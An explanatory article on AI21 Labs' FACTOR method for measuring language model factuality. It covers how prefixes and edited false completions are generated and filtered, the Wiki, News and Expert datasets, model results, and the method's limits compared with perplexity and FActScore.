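# AI21 Labs' research on factuality and hallucination, including the FACTOR method

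## What counts as a factual error by a language model, and how was it measured before FACTOR?

Amnon Shashua, Yoav Shoham and Ori Goshen founded AI21 Labs, an Israeli artificial intelligence company, in 2017. It builds language models, which are programs that assign probabilities to the next piece of text and can use them to generate text. Its main model families were Jurassic (2021) and Jamba (2024), and its main customers were businesses. AI21 describes its mission as building "trustworthy artificial intelligence". It halted work on Jamba and laid off most of its staff in May 2026, according to Calcalist's *After AI21 layoffs, Nebius emerges as home for remaining engineers*.

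Ten researchers at AI21 Labs, including Shashua and Shoham, proposed FACTOR in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) because they found fault with every existing way of measuring factual error. The method turns a collection of documents into a test of whether a language model favours true statements over similar false ones.

### Why fluent text can be false

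A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. At every position the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, as Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, write it:

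$$p(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Training adjusts a language model to give higher probability to the tokens that actually came next in human-written text, without checking whether the statements in that text are true. This favours a true statement when many documents repeat it, which is why a model can often complete "Dante was born in" correctly. But a sentence looks right mostly because of its grammar, topic and tone. These patterns appear in nearly every document, while the year a minor official took office may appear in only one or two, and a dozen other years would read equally well in its place.

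In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) gave a model with 530 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) the false sentence "Cancer can be prevented by drinking too much alcohol." The model continued with another grammatical but false sentence, "Cancer can be prevented by eating too much red meat."

Random sampling also causes factual errors. Programs often sample from the more likely tokens instead of always taking the most likely one, because text generated that way tends to repeat itself. As a result, a wrong name that the model ranks third will sometimes appear instead of the right one.

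### Factuality and groundedness

People use the word "hallucination" to mean either that a model's output is false or that it goes beyond the documents the model was given. The first is a failure of factuality. The second is a failure of groundedness, which means agreement with those documents, whether or not they are true.

Suppose a shop cut its refund period from 30 days to 14 in January, but its support chatbot still uses last year's handbook. When a customer asks about refunds, the chatbot answers "30 days". The answer is grounded, because the handbook supports it, but it is false. If the chatbot had guessed "14 days", the answer would have been true but ungrounded.

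FACTOR mainly concerns factuality, while AI21's commercial products mainly concern groundedness. Businesses that supply their own documents want answers that keep to them. Research on summarization usually calls groundedness "factual consistency", and Muhlgay and colleagues distinguish it from the factuality they study. A summary should follow from the text the model is given, but a true sentence in an article may contain facts that are not in the preceding paragraphs.

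In practice the boundary is less clear, because a tester needs some record of the world to check statements against. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this in *FActScore*, where a statement counts as correct if a source that readers trust supports it. They use Wikipedia as that source, but found a case in which it contained an error. Perplexity AI, which uses a search engine to answer questions, wrote that the 2014 film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala various awards for debut directors. A sentence in Wikipedia made the same claim, but a table there correctly listed only one award. FACTOR also depends on its source, because it treats the original sentences of its documents as true.

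### Log-probability and perplexity

The product of many probabilities soon becomes tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A token's logarithm, called its log-probability, is zero if the model gives the token a probability of 1, and more negative the less likely the token is. Dividing the sum of the log-probabilities by the number of tokens gives an average that can be compared between texts of different lengths.

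Perplexity turns this average into a positive number that measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

As an invented example, suppose a model is given the text "Dante was" and assigns probabilities of 0.125, 0.5 and 0.25 to the next three tokens, "born", "in" and "Florence". The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −2.079, −0.693 and −1.386, which sum to about −4.159 and average −1.386. The perplexity is e raised to the negative of that average, or e^1.386, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

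### Letting the model write, then checking the facts

The most direct way to measure how often a model writes false things is to let it write and check the result. Lee and colleagues gave models opening sentences, some true and some false, and collected the continuations. They discarded continuations with no facts to check, such as opinions and small talk, and compared the rest with Wikipedia in two ways. The named-entity error is the share of names in the text that do not occur in the relevant Wikipedia article. The entailment ratio is the share of continuations that a separate model classifies as following from the closest Wikipedia sentences.

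With true openings and random sampling, the named-entity error fell from 63.69% for a model with 126 million parameters to 33.30% for one with 530 billion. Always taking the most likely token lowered the largest model's error further, to 20.85%, but raised repetition from 0.13% to 15.88% on the paper's measure. The error score therefore depends on both the model and how its tokens are picked.

The checks are also crude, since the named-entity test accepts a real name in the wrong role and rejects a correct name that the article omits. Lee and colleagues compared their two measures with human fact-checking of 200 continuations. The entailment ratio correlated at 0.81 with the labels of an expert, who was one of the authors, but at only 0.47 with a majority vote that also included two crowd workers.

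FActScore, the measure that Min and colleagues introduced, is finer. They observed that 40% of the sentences ChatGPT wrote mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict on a sentence loses a good deal. Their method breaks a text into atomic facts, short statements that each convey one piece of information, and checks each against Wikipedia. For a text *y*, the score is:

$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of atomic facts in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of atomic facts in } y}$$

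A biography scores 75% if 15 of its 20 atomic facts are supported. A model's score is the average over the prompts it doesn't refuse to answer.

Min and colleagues prompted three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to split and check the results. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI 71.5%. Perplexity AI could have scored 100% by copying the right Wikipedia page. Human checking cost about four dollars per biography, so the team also built automatic estimators. The best estimator differed from system to system, but for each system it came within two percentage points of the human score. This comparison used only total scores, in which mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

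The score counts every atomic fact equally, so a wrong birthplace lowers it no more than a wrong minor detail. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, restates this assumption. The score also measures precision but not recall, so it does not penalise a text for leaving things out. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored about the same, although GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's contained 37. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) addresses the trade-off between precision and recall. It proposes training a model to give as much information as it can while meeting a level of factuality that the user sets.

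Muhlgay and colleagues object that both methods test whichever facts the model tends to produce. The sample is therefore mostly common facts, to which the model assigns high probability, and includes very few rare ones.

There is good evidence that the choice of facts affects the score. ChatGPT's FActScore fell from 80% to 16% as the people in the biographies became more obscure. The choice can also reverse a conclusion. Lee and colleagues found larger models more factual, whereas larger models had been less truthful on TruthfulQA, an earlier benchmark of common misconceptions. They attributed the difference to the kind of knowledge tested.

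The objection is somewhat too strong for FActScore, because Min and colleagues controlled the topics by choosing which people the models wrote about, deliberately including obscure ones. But they could not control which facts about each person came up. A biography that gives only a politician's nationality and profession may score perfectly, even if the reader wanted the dates in office. This lack of control would matter to a law firm or a hospital that needs to know how a model handles the contents of particular documents. But sampling measures errors in text that a model actually writes, which is what users see, and Muhlgay and colleagues describe their approach and sampling as complementary.

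### Fill-in-the-blank probes

Petroni and colleagues controlled which facts they tested by choosing them in advance for LAMA, a set of fill-in-the-blank tests. Each fact consisted of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). For each relation they wrote a template by hand ("[S] was born in [O]"), inserted the subject and left the object blank. The model ranked about 21,000 candidate tokens for the blank, and the main measure was how often the correct token ranked first or among the first few. One part of LAMA covered 41 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with up to 1,000 facts for each.

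This control made the task narrow and artificial. Every answer had to be a single token, which ruled out many names and led Petroni and colleagues to drop whole relations. They also found that a model could score higher or lower with a different template for the same relation, and argued that LAMA therefore gives a lower bound on the factual knowledge a model contains.

Later results make that reading doubtful. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) altered LAMA by inserting negations or putting a misleading word before a statement, as in "Talk? Birds can ___". The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) reports that such changes sharply reduced the accuracy of BERT, which Petroni and colleagues had ranked best. It also reports that BERT could guess some answers from shallow cues in the wording. Such guesses inflate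 the score and make a right answer on a probe weaker evidence of knowledge.

Muhlgay and colleagues call the setting of these probes "simplified, synthetic". Each probe is a one-line template with a blank for one token, whereas a model that continues a news article has to produce a whole sentence and has several paragraphs of context, some of which may be relevant to the next fact.

### Perplexity as a stand-in

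Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts a text, requires neither templates nor fact-checkers. Researchers computed it on factual text, such as Wikipedia articles, and commonly used it to judge retrieval augmentation, which means finding relevant documents and adding them to the model's input before it writes or scores text. They took lower perplexity as a sign that the documents had helped.

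Perplexity is computed over every token, but only a few of them carry facts. It can therefore be a very misleading measure of factual accuracy, as the Dante example shows. The table adds a second model to that example, again with invented probabilities.

| | "born" | "in" | "Florence" | Perplexity of "born in Florence" | Probability of "Rome" in place of "Florence" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.03125 |
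| Model B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 4 | 0.125 |

The two models have the same perplexity on the true sentence, but Model A gives Florence eight times the probability of Rome, while Model B gives Rome twice the probability of Florence. Model B makes up for predicting the city poorly by predicting "born" well, but that word is a choice of phrasing, and the sentence could have begun another way and still been true. Perplexity also does not include the probability of "Rome", because it is computed only on the text as it stands. Lee and colleagues used perplexity to measure fluency and used separate measures for factuality.

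Perplexity is related to factual knowledge, since a model that gave Florence a higher probability, with everything else equal, would have a lower perplexity. But a difference in perplexity between two models could come from facts, style, grammar or any mixture of these.

By 2023, a tester had to choose between fixing the facts in advance and studying natural text. Perplexity could be measured on any natural text the tester chose, but it did not isolate the facts in that text. Muhlgay and colleagues concluded that no existing metric for factuality combined a "controlled set of facts" with a "generation setting". Contrastive tests, which compare a correct example with a nearly identical wrong one, were already common in machine translation and other areas. FACTOR applies that idea to whole sentences in their original documents.

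## How does FACTOR turn a collection of documents into a test?

FACTOR stands for Factual Assessment via Corpus TransfORmation. A corpus is a collection of documents. Each test item has a prefix, the text of a document up to some sentence, and four completions, which are candidate versions of that sentence. One completion is the original, and the other three are false variants that a language model wrote by editing it. Muhlgay and colleagues wanted each variant to contain a false claim, be grammatical and differ from the original by only a few words. Without the last two requirements, a tested model could often pick the original by its style alone.

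### Choosing a sentence and its prefix

The program takes one sentence from each document, skipping headlines and sentences of fewer than ten words. Everything before that sentence becomes the prefix. A company with 500 reports would get at most 500 items. The program does not select sentences by importance, so an item may concern a drug's safe dose or the year its maker moved offices.

### Five kinds of error

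The false variants should be false in different ways, so Muhlgay and colleagues borrowed a classification of errors from *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021). The classification divides the mistakes in machine-written summaries into seven types, and FACTOR uses five of them.

Muhlgay and colleagues illustrate the types with a text about a man named Donne. In the prefix, he becomes the first Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands in 1982. The original completion is "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985." The table shows one edit of each type.

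| Error type | What is wrong | Edit to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | The subject or object of a statement | "Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu" becomes "the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands" |
| Predicate | The action or relation | "became" becomes "declined the position of" |
| Circumstance | The time, place or manner | "1985" becomes "1987" |
| Coreference | The person or thing a pronoun refers to | "his" and "he" become "her" and "she" |
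| Link | The order or cause that connects two events | "After" becomes "Before" |

FACTOR leaves out two of the types, statements that the source article does not contain and sentences too ungrammatical to understand. The first is unsuitable because the true next sentence of an article usually also adds something that the prefix lacks, and the second because a model could reject a garbled sentence without any factual knowledge.

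### Writing the false versions

The program first checks what a sentence contains to see which types of edit it allows. A noun allows an entity error, a verb allows a predicate error, and a pronoun allows a coreference error. Circumstance errors need a place, date or time, and link errors need a word from a fixed list of causal and temporal connectives.

For each suitable error type, Muhlgay and colleagues prompted OpenAI's InstructGPT (davinci-003) with instructions, worked examples, the sentence and the text just before it. They left the preceding text out of the prompt for link errors because InstructGPT tended to repeat it. They requested several contradictions in one response, which in early trials gave more varied results than sampling them separately.

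InstructGPT had to describe each edit before making it. For the coreference error in the Donne sentence, it first wrote that "his" would change to "her" and then wrote the whole altered sentence. Muhlgay and colleagues added this planning step to keep the edits small.

Some of the worked examples in the prompts are flawed. In one, about the Madonna song "Sorry", the original sentence credits the Pet Shop Boys with one of the remixes and a supposed contradiction credits Depeche Mode. The song had many remixes, so both sentences could be true. The link prompt includes an ungrammatical example, in which an industry's decline "caused significant job losses, was the result of a population decline". Language models tend to imitate the examples in a prompt, so such flaws could easily recur in the output.

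Nobody can now repeat this stage exactly, because it used davinci-003, which OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* would be unavailable from 4 January 2024. The existing datasets still work, but anyone building a new one has to use another model and should recheck the filter settings, because Muhlgay and colleagues chose them for davinci-003's output.

### Filtering and selecting

The program applies two filters to the candidates. One removes those that do not contradict the original sentence. It uses an inference model, which reads two passages and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The model here is a version of DeBERTa-large, a language model from Microsoft, trained on labelled pairs of sentences. A candidate $c$ passes if:

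$$p_{\text{NLI}}\big(\text{contradiction}\mid [t_{\text{near}};c^{+}],\,[t_{\text{near}};c]\big)>\tau_{\text{NLI}}$$

Here $c^{+}$ is the original sentence, $t_{\text{near}}$ is the last part of the prefix and $\tau_{\text{NLI}}$ is the threshold. Both passages begin with $t_{\text{near}}$, which gives the inference model some context for words such as "he".

To set the threshold, Muhlgay and colleagues labelled 40 samples by hand and tried values from 0.1 to 0.9. They chose 0.6 because it gave the highest precision, 96%, without discarding more than 35% of the samples. Precision here means the share of accepted candidates that really were contradictions. But at 0.6 the filter discarded 87.5% of the coreference candidates, so they lowered the threshold to 0.3 for that type, which still discarded 75%.

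This filter compares a candidate only with the original sentence, so if the document is wrong, one of the "false" completions may be true.

The other filter removes candidates that read badly. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, computes the average log-probability per token of the candidate and of the original, both without the prefix. The candidate passes if:

$$\frac{\log p(c)}{|c|}>\frac{\log p(c^{+})}{|c^{+}|}-\tau_{\text{LM}}$$

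Here $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the candidate, and the margin $\tau_{\text{LM}}$ is 0.2. If the original averages −3.0, a candidate must average more than −3.2. A candidate's perplexity can therefore be at most about 22% higher than the original's.

This filter is less reliable, with a precision of 78% on samples that Muhlgay and colleagues labelled for fluency and self-consistency. Probability is only an indirect sign of either. An unusual surname can lower the average probability of a well-formed sentence, and a fluent sentence with an impossible sequence of dates can pass the filter.

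The program selects three of the remaining candidates, each with a different type of error unless too few candidates remain to allow it.

### Scoring a model

The tested model does not write anything. A program gives it the prefix $t$ followed by each completion in turn and records the log-probability of the completion. The model is right on an item if the original has the highest average per token:

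$$c^{+}=\underset{c\,\in\,\{c^{+},\,c_1^{-},\,c_2^{-},\,c_3^{-}\}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\frac{\log p(c\mid t)}{|c|}$$

The three $c^{-}$ are the false completions, and "argmax" means the completion for which the fraction is largest. FACTOR accuracy is the share of items on which the model ranks the original completion above all three false ones, with no partial credit for ranking it above only two. Random guessing would score 25%.

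The numbers in this example are invented:

| Completion | Total log-probability | Tokens | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −24.0 | 16 | −1.5 |
| False 1 | −25.6 | 16 | −1.6 |
| False 2 | −22.4 | 14 | −1.6 |
| False 3 | −27.0 | 15 | −1.8 |

The original has the highest average, so the model is right. It would have been wrong if totals were compared instead, because False 2 has the highest total. False 2 has two fewer tokens than the original, and each extra token usually lowers the total.

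Averaging also has problems. The research group EleutherAI points out in *Multiple choice normalization* that models divide text into tokens differently, so two models that assign the same total to every text can still have different averages. Its testing software avoids this by dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens. Oostermeijer (2026) found in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* that dividing by length frequently overcorrects on multiple-choice benchmarks, creating a bias towards longer answers, and proposed a scoring rule with an explicit assumption about answer length. FACTOR should be affected less than most such tests because its completions are usually similar in length, but a difference of a token or two can still decide a close item.

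The comparison removes much of the influence of phrasing that makes perplexity misleading. When two completions have the same length and begin with the same words, those words add the same amount to both scores, so the result depends only on the edited words and whatever follows them. In the earlier Dante example, if the models had to choose between Florence and Rome, Model A would be right and Model B wrong.

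Scoring a model takes little work once the items exist, since it needs no fact-checking. But the tester needs access to the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies. In 2023 OpenAI listed log-probabilities among the features still missing from its interface for chat models, so an outsider could not have used that interface to run FACTOR on GPT-4.

### The three datasets

The first version of the paper, from July 2023, had two datasets, Wiki-FACTOR and News-FACTOR. Muhlgay and colleagues added a third, Expert-FACTOR, in the version they published in March 2024 at EACL, a European conference on computational linguistics. AI21 Labs released all three datasets and code for testing models on them.

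Wiki-FACTOR has 2,994 items from Wikipedia articles in the validation split of The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. Developers hold the validation split back from training. News-FACTOR has 1,036 items from Reuters articles published after 1 October 2021, which Muhlgay and colleagues extracted from RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages. They chose documents that the models they tested had not trained on, although a model could still have learned the same facts from other documents.

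Expert-FACTOR has only 236 items. They come from *ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a set of questions and answers collected from people with formal education and at least three years' work in their field. *ExpertQA* has 2,177 questions in 32 fields, including medicine and law. One question is why gallic acid has an affinity with trivalent iron ions. Muhlgay and colleagues used the validation and test splits, a fifth of the questions, and treated each question and its answer as one document.

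This source suits FACTOR's aim of testing rare facts, but its answers are less reliable than they may appear. GPT-4, Bing Chat and similar systems wrote them, and the expert who had asked each question corrected the answer. Before correction, the experts rated only a little over half of the claims as definitely correct. Malaviya and colleagues asked them for a "best effort attempt" at making each claim factual, so a "true" completion in Expert-FACTOR may depend on one person's judgement. Expert-FACTOR is also small, with 236 items, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, compared with about two for Wiki-FACTOR.

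### Checking the false completions by hand

Muhlgay and colleagues checked samples of the finished items against the requirements they had set. The percentages below are shares of the false completions they examined. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn the original completion into the false one.

| | Wiki-FACTOR | News-FACTOR | Expert-FACTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 138 | 100 | 80 |
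| False completions checked | 414 | 300 | 240 |
| Share actually false | 97.6% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| Share that is fluent | 94.0% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Share that is self-consistent | 87.4% | 87.3% | 83.8% |
| Mean edit distance | 2.3 | 2.1 | 4.0 |
| Entity errors | 42.8% | 48.0% | 38.8% |
| Predicate errors | 25.4% | 31.3% | 47.1% |
| Circumstance errors | 24.2% | 16.0% | 7.1% |
| Coreference errors | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.9% |
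| Link errors | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.2% |

The generation and filtering stages generally produce completions that are false and fluent. About 2% of the completions were not false, so a model will occasionally lose a point for preferring an acceptable sentence.

The altered sentences are weaker on self-consistency. Muhlgay and colleagues give the example "They got married in 2010 and divorced in 2017", with 2017 changed to 2009. A model with no information about the couple can still reject the altered sentence, because a divorce cannot come before the marriage. This makes the item easier without testing the fact in question. A model that rules out one completion this way and guesses among the rest will be right a third of the time instead of a quarter. The entity error in the Donne example has a similar weakness, because he already holds the Cook Islands post in the prefix, and the altered sentence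 has him finish his term and then take up the same post.

About one in eight completions in Wiki-FACTOR and News-FACTOR, and one in six in Expert-FACTOR, were not self-consistent, so Muhlgay and colleagues overstate the result when they describe almost every completion as self-consistent. Each item has three false completions, so if the failures are independent, about a third of Wiki-FACTOR items and two-fifths of Expert-FACTOR items contain at least one that contradicts itself.

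Some error types are also much more common than others. Entity and predicate errors together make up 68% of the false completions in Wiki-FACTOR, 79% in News-FACTOR and 86% in Expert-FACTOR, while coreference and link errors together account for less than 8% in each. These shares are approximate because people often disagree about which type an error belongs to. When Pagnoni and colleagues had three annotators classify errors in summaries, the annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

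Muhlgay and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the fact that more sentences suit entity, predicate and circumstance errors. The contradiction filter probably adds to the imbalance, since it discarded three-quarters of the coreference candidates in the trial samples. The mix therefore reflects which edits are easy to make and verify rather than how often models make each mistake. In the multi-sentence news summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues studied, coreference errors were one of the two most common types. A model that often confuses who did what across sentences could still have high FACTOR accuracy.

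## What did the FACTOR experiments find, and how far can the score be trusted?

Muhlgay and colleagues tested 17 openly available models from three families: GPT-2 from OpenAI, GPT-Neo from EleutherAI and OPT from Meta. The models ranged from 110 million to 66 billion parameters. All came out between 2019 and 2022, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Larger models generally scored higher

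Within each model family, larger models generally had higher FACTOR accuracy. All scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, but even the best made many mistakes.

| Dataset | Best model | FACTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki-FACTOR | GPT-NeoX-20B | 58.0% |
| News-FACTOR | OPT-66B | 68.1% |
| Expert-FACTOR | OPT-30B | 55.9% |

Training data also seemed to matter. The GPT-Neo family led on Wikipedia and the OPT family led on news. On Wiki-FACTOR, GPT-NeoX-20B scored slightly higher than OPT-66B's 57.7% with less than a third as many parameters. OPT-30B's lead over OPT-66B on Expert-FACTOR may be due to chance, because that dataset is small.

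### Perplexity sometimes ranked models differently

Muhlgay and colleagues also measured each model's perplexity on 300 of the Wikipedia articles behind Wiki-FACTOR. Models with lower perplexity usually had higher FACTOR accuracy, but two pairs of models did not follow this pattern.

| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) | Wiki-FACTOR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-2.7B | 9.0 | 46.3% |
| OPT-2.7B | 10.1 | 46.6% |
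| GPT-J-6B | 7.4 | 53.5% |
| OPT-66B | 7.6 | 57.7% |

The two 2.7B models are effectively tied on accuracy, since the 0.3-point difference between them is about nine of the 2,994 items. The gap between GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B is about 126 items, which is too large to attribute to chance. FACTOR therefore measures something that perplexity does not. To find out whether it is factuality, Muhlgay and colleagues had to look at text the models wrote.

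### Comparing the score with what models write

Muhlgay and colleagues chose GPT-J-6B and OPT-66B for this check because the models had similar perplexity but different FACTOR accuracy. Each test used one original sentence and one of its false versions. The model received the prefix and the words that the two sentences shared before the edit, and then continued freely. In the earlier example about Donne, it would continue from "After completing his term, he". They labelled the continuation true if it said that he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu, false if it contradicted this, and neutral if it did neither.

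For each model, they sampled 100 pairs that it got right, meaning that it gave the original a higher average log-probability than the false version, and 100 that it got wrong. Getting a pair right is easier than getting a FACTOR item right, because the original has to score higher than only one false sentence instead of three. With three continuations per pair, there were 1,200 in total. They discarded 14.5% of these, either for bad formatting or because the supposedly false sentence did not contradict the original.

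| Model | Group | Neutral | True, among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | Right | 62.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-J-6B | Wrong | 48.8% | 10.5% |
| GPT-J-6B | All, weighted | 59.5% | 24.8% |
| OPT-66B | Right | 54.1% | 46.6% |
| OPT-66B | Wrong | 55.1% | 4.6% |
| OPT-66B | All, weighted | 54.3% | 38.8% |

The weighted rows reflect how often each model was right across all the pairs in Wiki-FACTOR.

Both models wrote the truth far more often about facts for which they had ranked the true sentence above the false ones. This is good evidence that the ranking partly predicts what a model will write. But the samples are small. If the discarded texts were spread evenly across the groups, each group had only 100 to 130 non-neutral texts, and the 4.6% for OPT-66B is about five true texts.

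The comparison between the two models is much weaker evidence. Muhlgay and colleagues conclude from it that FACTOR is a better proxy for factuality than perplexity is, but they compared only one pair of models, one of which is eleven times the size of the other. A larger model might write more true statements for many reasons.

The published shares also imply that both models were right on about 80% of pairs. If GPT-J-6B had been right as often as OPT-66B, its overall figure would have risen by less than one percentage point. Nearly all of the 14-point gap comes from the "right" group, where OPT-66B was more likely to write the fact it preferred. In this check, the model with the higher FACTOR accuracy also wrote true statements more often, but the pairwise preferences explain very little of the difference.

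### Preferring a true sentence is not the same as writing one

Even in the "right" groups, 70% of GPT-J-6B's non-neutral continuations and 53% of OPT-66B's were false. A model can rank the true completion first and still write a false one, because FACTOR compares the truth with only three alternatives, whereas a model that is writing can use its whole vocabulary. In the earlier Dante example, Model A gave "Florence" a higher probability than "Rome", but with random sampling it would write "Florence" only a quarter of the time.

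Research on other multiple-choice tests has found the same problem. *Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) found that answers chosen by their probability agreed poorly with the answers that models generated. *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust* (2024) reports that the best-performing method for one OpenAI model varied across conditions. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case where a model scored perfectly on the paper's measure of knowing an answer but was very unlikely to generate that answer even once in repeated attempts.

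In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how closely several ways of grading a model agreed with a check of its written answers to difficult mathematics questions. One method, like FACTOR's, picked the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. Its agreement with the check was 0.07, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

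That figure probably exaggerates the problem for FACTOR. Probability scoring doesn't let a model write out its working before answering, which it can otherwise do for a mathematics question, but recalling where someone was born needs little working. The human annotation also found a clear link between the completions a model prefers and what it writes. Still, a FACTOR accuracy of 58% doesn't mean that 58% of a model's statements will be true.

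### Adding retrieved documents

Six of the seven people behind *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Ram, Levine and colleagues, 2023) also worked on FACTOR. Their method, In-Context RALM, is a form of retrieval augmentation that leaves the model itself unchanged. Muhlgay and colleagues used it on FACTOR as follows:

1. The program takes the last 32 tokens of the text so far as a search query.
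2. It searches Wikipedia with BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rarer words more weight.
3. It places the top passage before the text in the model's input, cutting the oldest part of the text if the input is too long.
4. The model computes probabilities for the next 8 tokens.
5. The program repeats the search with the newest 32 tokens and replaces the passage.

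The probability of a whole text is then:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{j=0}^{n/s-1}\;\prod_{i=1}^{s}p\big(x_{sj+i}\mid[R(q_j);\,x_{<sj+i}]\big)$$

Here $s$ is the number of tokens between searches, $q_j$ is the query and $R(q_j)$ is the passage retrieved for it. Ram and colleagues searched every 4 tokens in their own experiments. More frequent searches lowered perplexity but took more computation. Queries of about 32 tokens worked best with BM25, probably because shorter ones lacked context and longer ones gave too much weight to old text.

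Retrieval greatly lowered perplexity for small models. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, it reduced the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 model from 37.5 to 29.6 and allowed an OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters to match one with 66 billion. LLaMA-33B, a later model from Meta, improved only from 6.3 to 6.1. LLaMA-33B was much larger than GPT-2 and, unlike GPT-2, had trained on Wikipedia.

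Ram and colleagues also tested written answers. Adding two passages from a different search system raised LLaMA-13B's score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 12.0% to 31.0%. This is more direct evidence of fewer factual errors than a change in perplexity, although short answers are easier to look up than the contents of a long article.

On Wiki-FACTOR, retrieval improved every GPT-Neo and OPT model that Muhlgay and colleagues tested. They removed the test articles from the search collection so that retrieval couldn't return the original sentence. The relative gains were smaller than the perplexity gains that Ram and colleagues had reported. The comparison is rough, because the texts were different and the searches were half as frequent, but smaller gains make sense because a passage on the right topic makes names and phrases easier to predict in both true and false completions.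 The later searches also include words from the completion, so a false name can bring up a passage about the wrong person.

A search system can't be relied on to filter out false statements either. In *Fact or Facsimile?*, Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025) used FACTOR to test 12 systems that find or rank documents, each built by further training a language model. The original language models typically scored 60–70%, while the document-finding systems typically scored 25–35%, close to guessing. These systems look for text similar to the query, and a sentence with one wrong name is nearly as similar as the correct one.

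### Other ways to get an item right

A model can answer a FACTOR item correctly without already knowing the fact, because the prefix may state it. If a news article opens by saying that a minister resigned on Tuesday, the model can use that opening to get a later sentence about "Tuesday's resignation" right. Muhlgay and colleagues suggest that this may be why every model scored higher on news than on the other datasets, but they left the analysis to future work. Rerunning the test without the prefix would be a simple first step.

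A model has to use the earlier paragraphs to continue a report accurately, so rewarding this in the score isn't a flaw for that purpose. But a developer can't tell from the score whether the model has learned the facts or is just good at using context.

Machine-written alternatives may also contain clues to the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It was right 39% of the time on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with four options. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring the total to ten, and the classifier was right 41% of the time, about four times the rate of guessing.

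FACTOR has an especially obvious clue of this kind. All three false completions are edits of the original, usually in different places, so the original tends to be the most similar to the others. If one false version of the Donne sentence has "1987", another "declined the position of" and the third "Before", anyone can recover the original by choosing the majority wording at each point, without knowing who Donne was.

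A model can't use this clue in FACTOR, because the benchmark scores each completion separately. Odd wording could still lower the probability of a false completion, but the fluency filter limits how odd the wording can be.

The clue becomes a problem when testers want to include commercial models that don't reveal their token probabilities. For this reason, *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) had to use generated answers for closed models. Testers can also show a model all the options and ask it to choose, which *In Case You Missed It* (2024) recommends for many multiple-choice tests, partly because it gives comparable scores for closed models. But on FACTOR, a model could then choose the right sentence by comparing the wording of the options.

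### Later scores on FACTOR

Researchers have mostly used FACTOR to test ways of making an existing model more factual without retraining it. In *DoLa*, Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) hypothesised that factual knowledge emerges in a model's later layers, so they favoured tokens whose predicted probability grew between an early layer and the final one. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.2% on Wiki-FACTOR and from 58.3% to 62.0% on News-FACTOR. For LLaMA-65B, the gain on Wiki-FACTOR was only 0.2 points, or about six items.

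In *SH2*, Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) picked out the tokens that were hardest for a model to predict, which are often names and other content words. They repeated these tokens before the text and amplified the resulting change in the model's predictions. LLaMA-7B's score rose to 63.1% on Wiki-FACTOR and 65.5% on News-FACTOR, but Mistral-7B gained only 0.1 points on Wiki-FACTOR.

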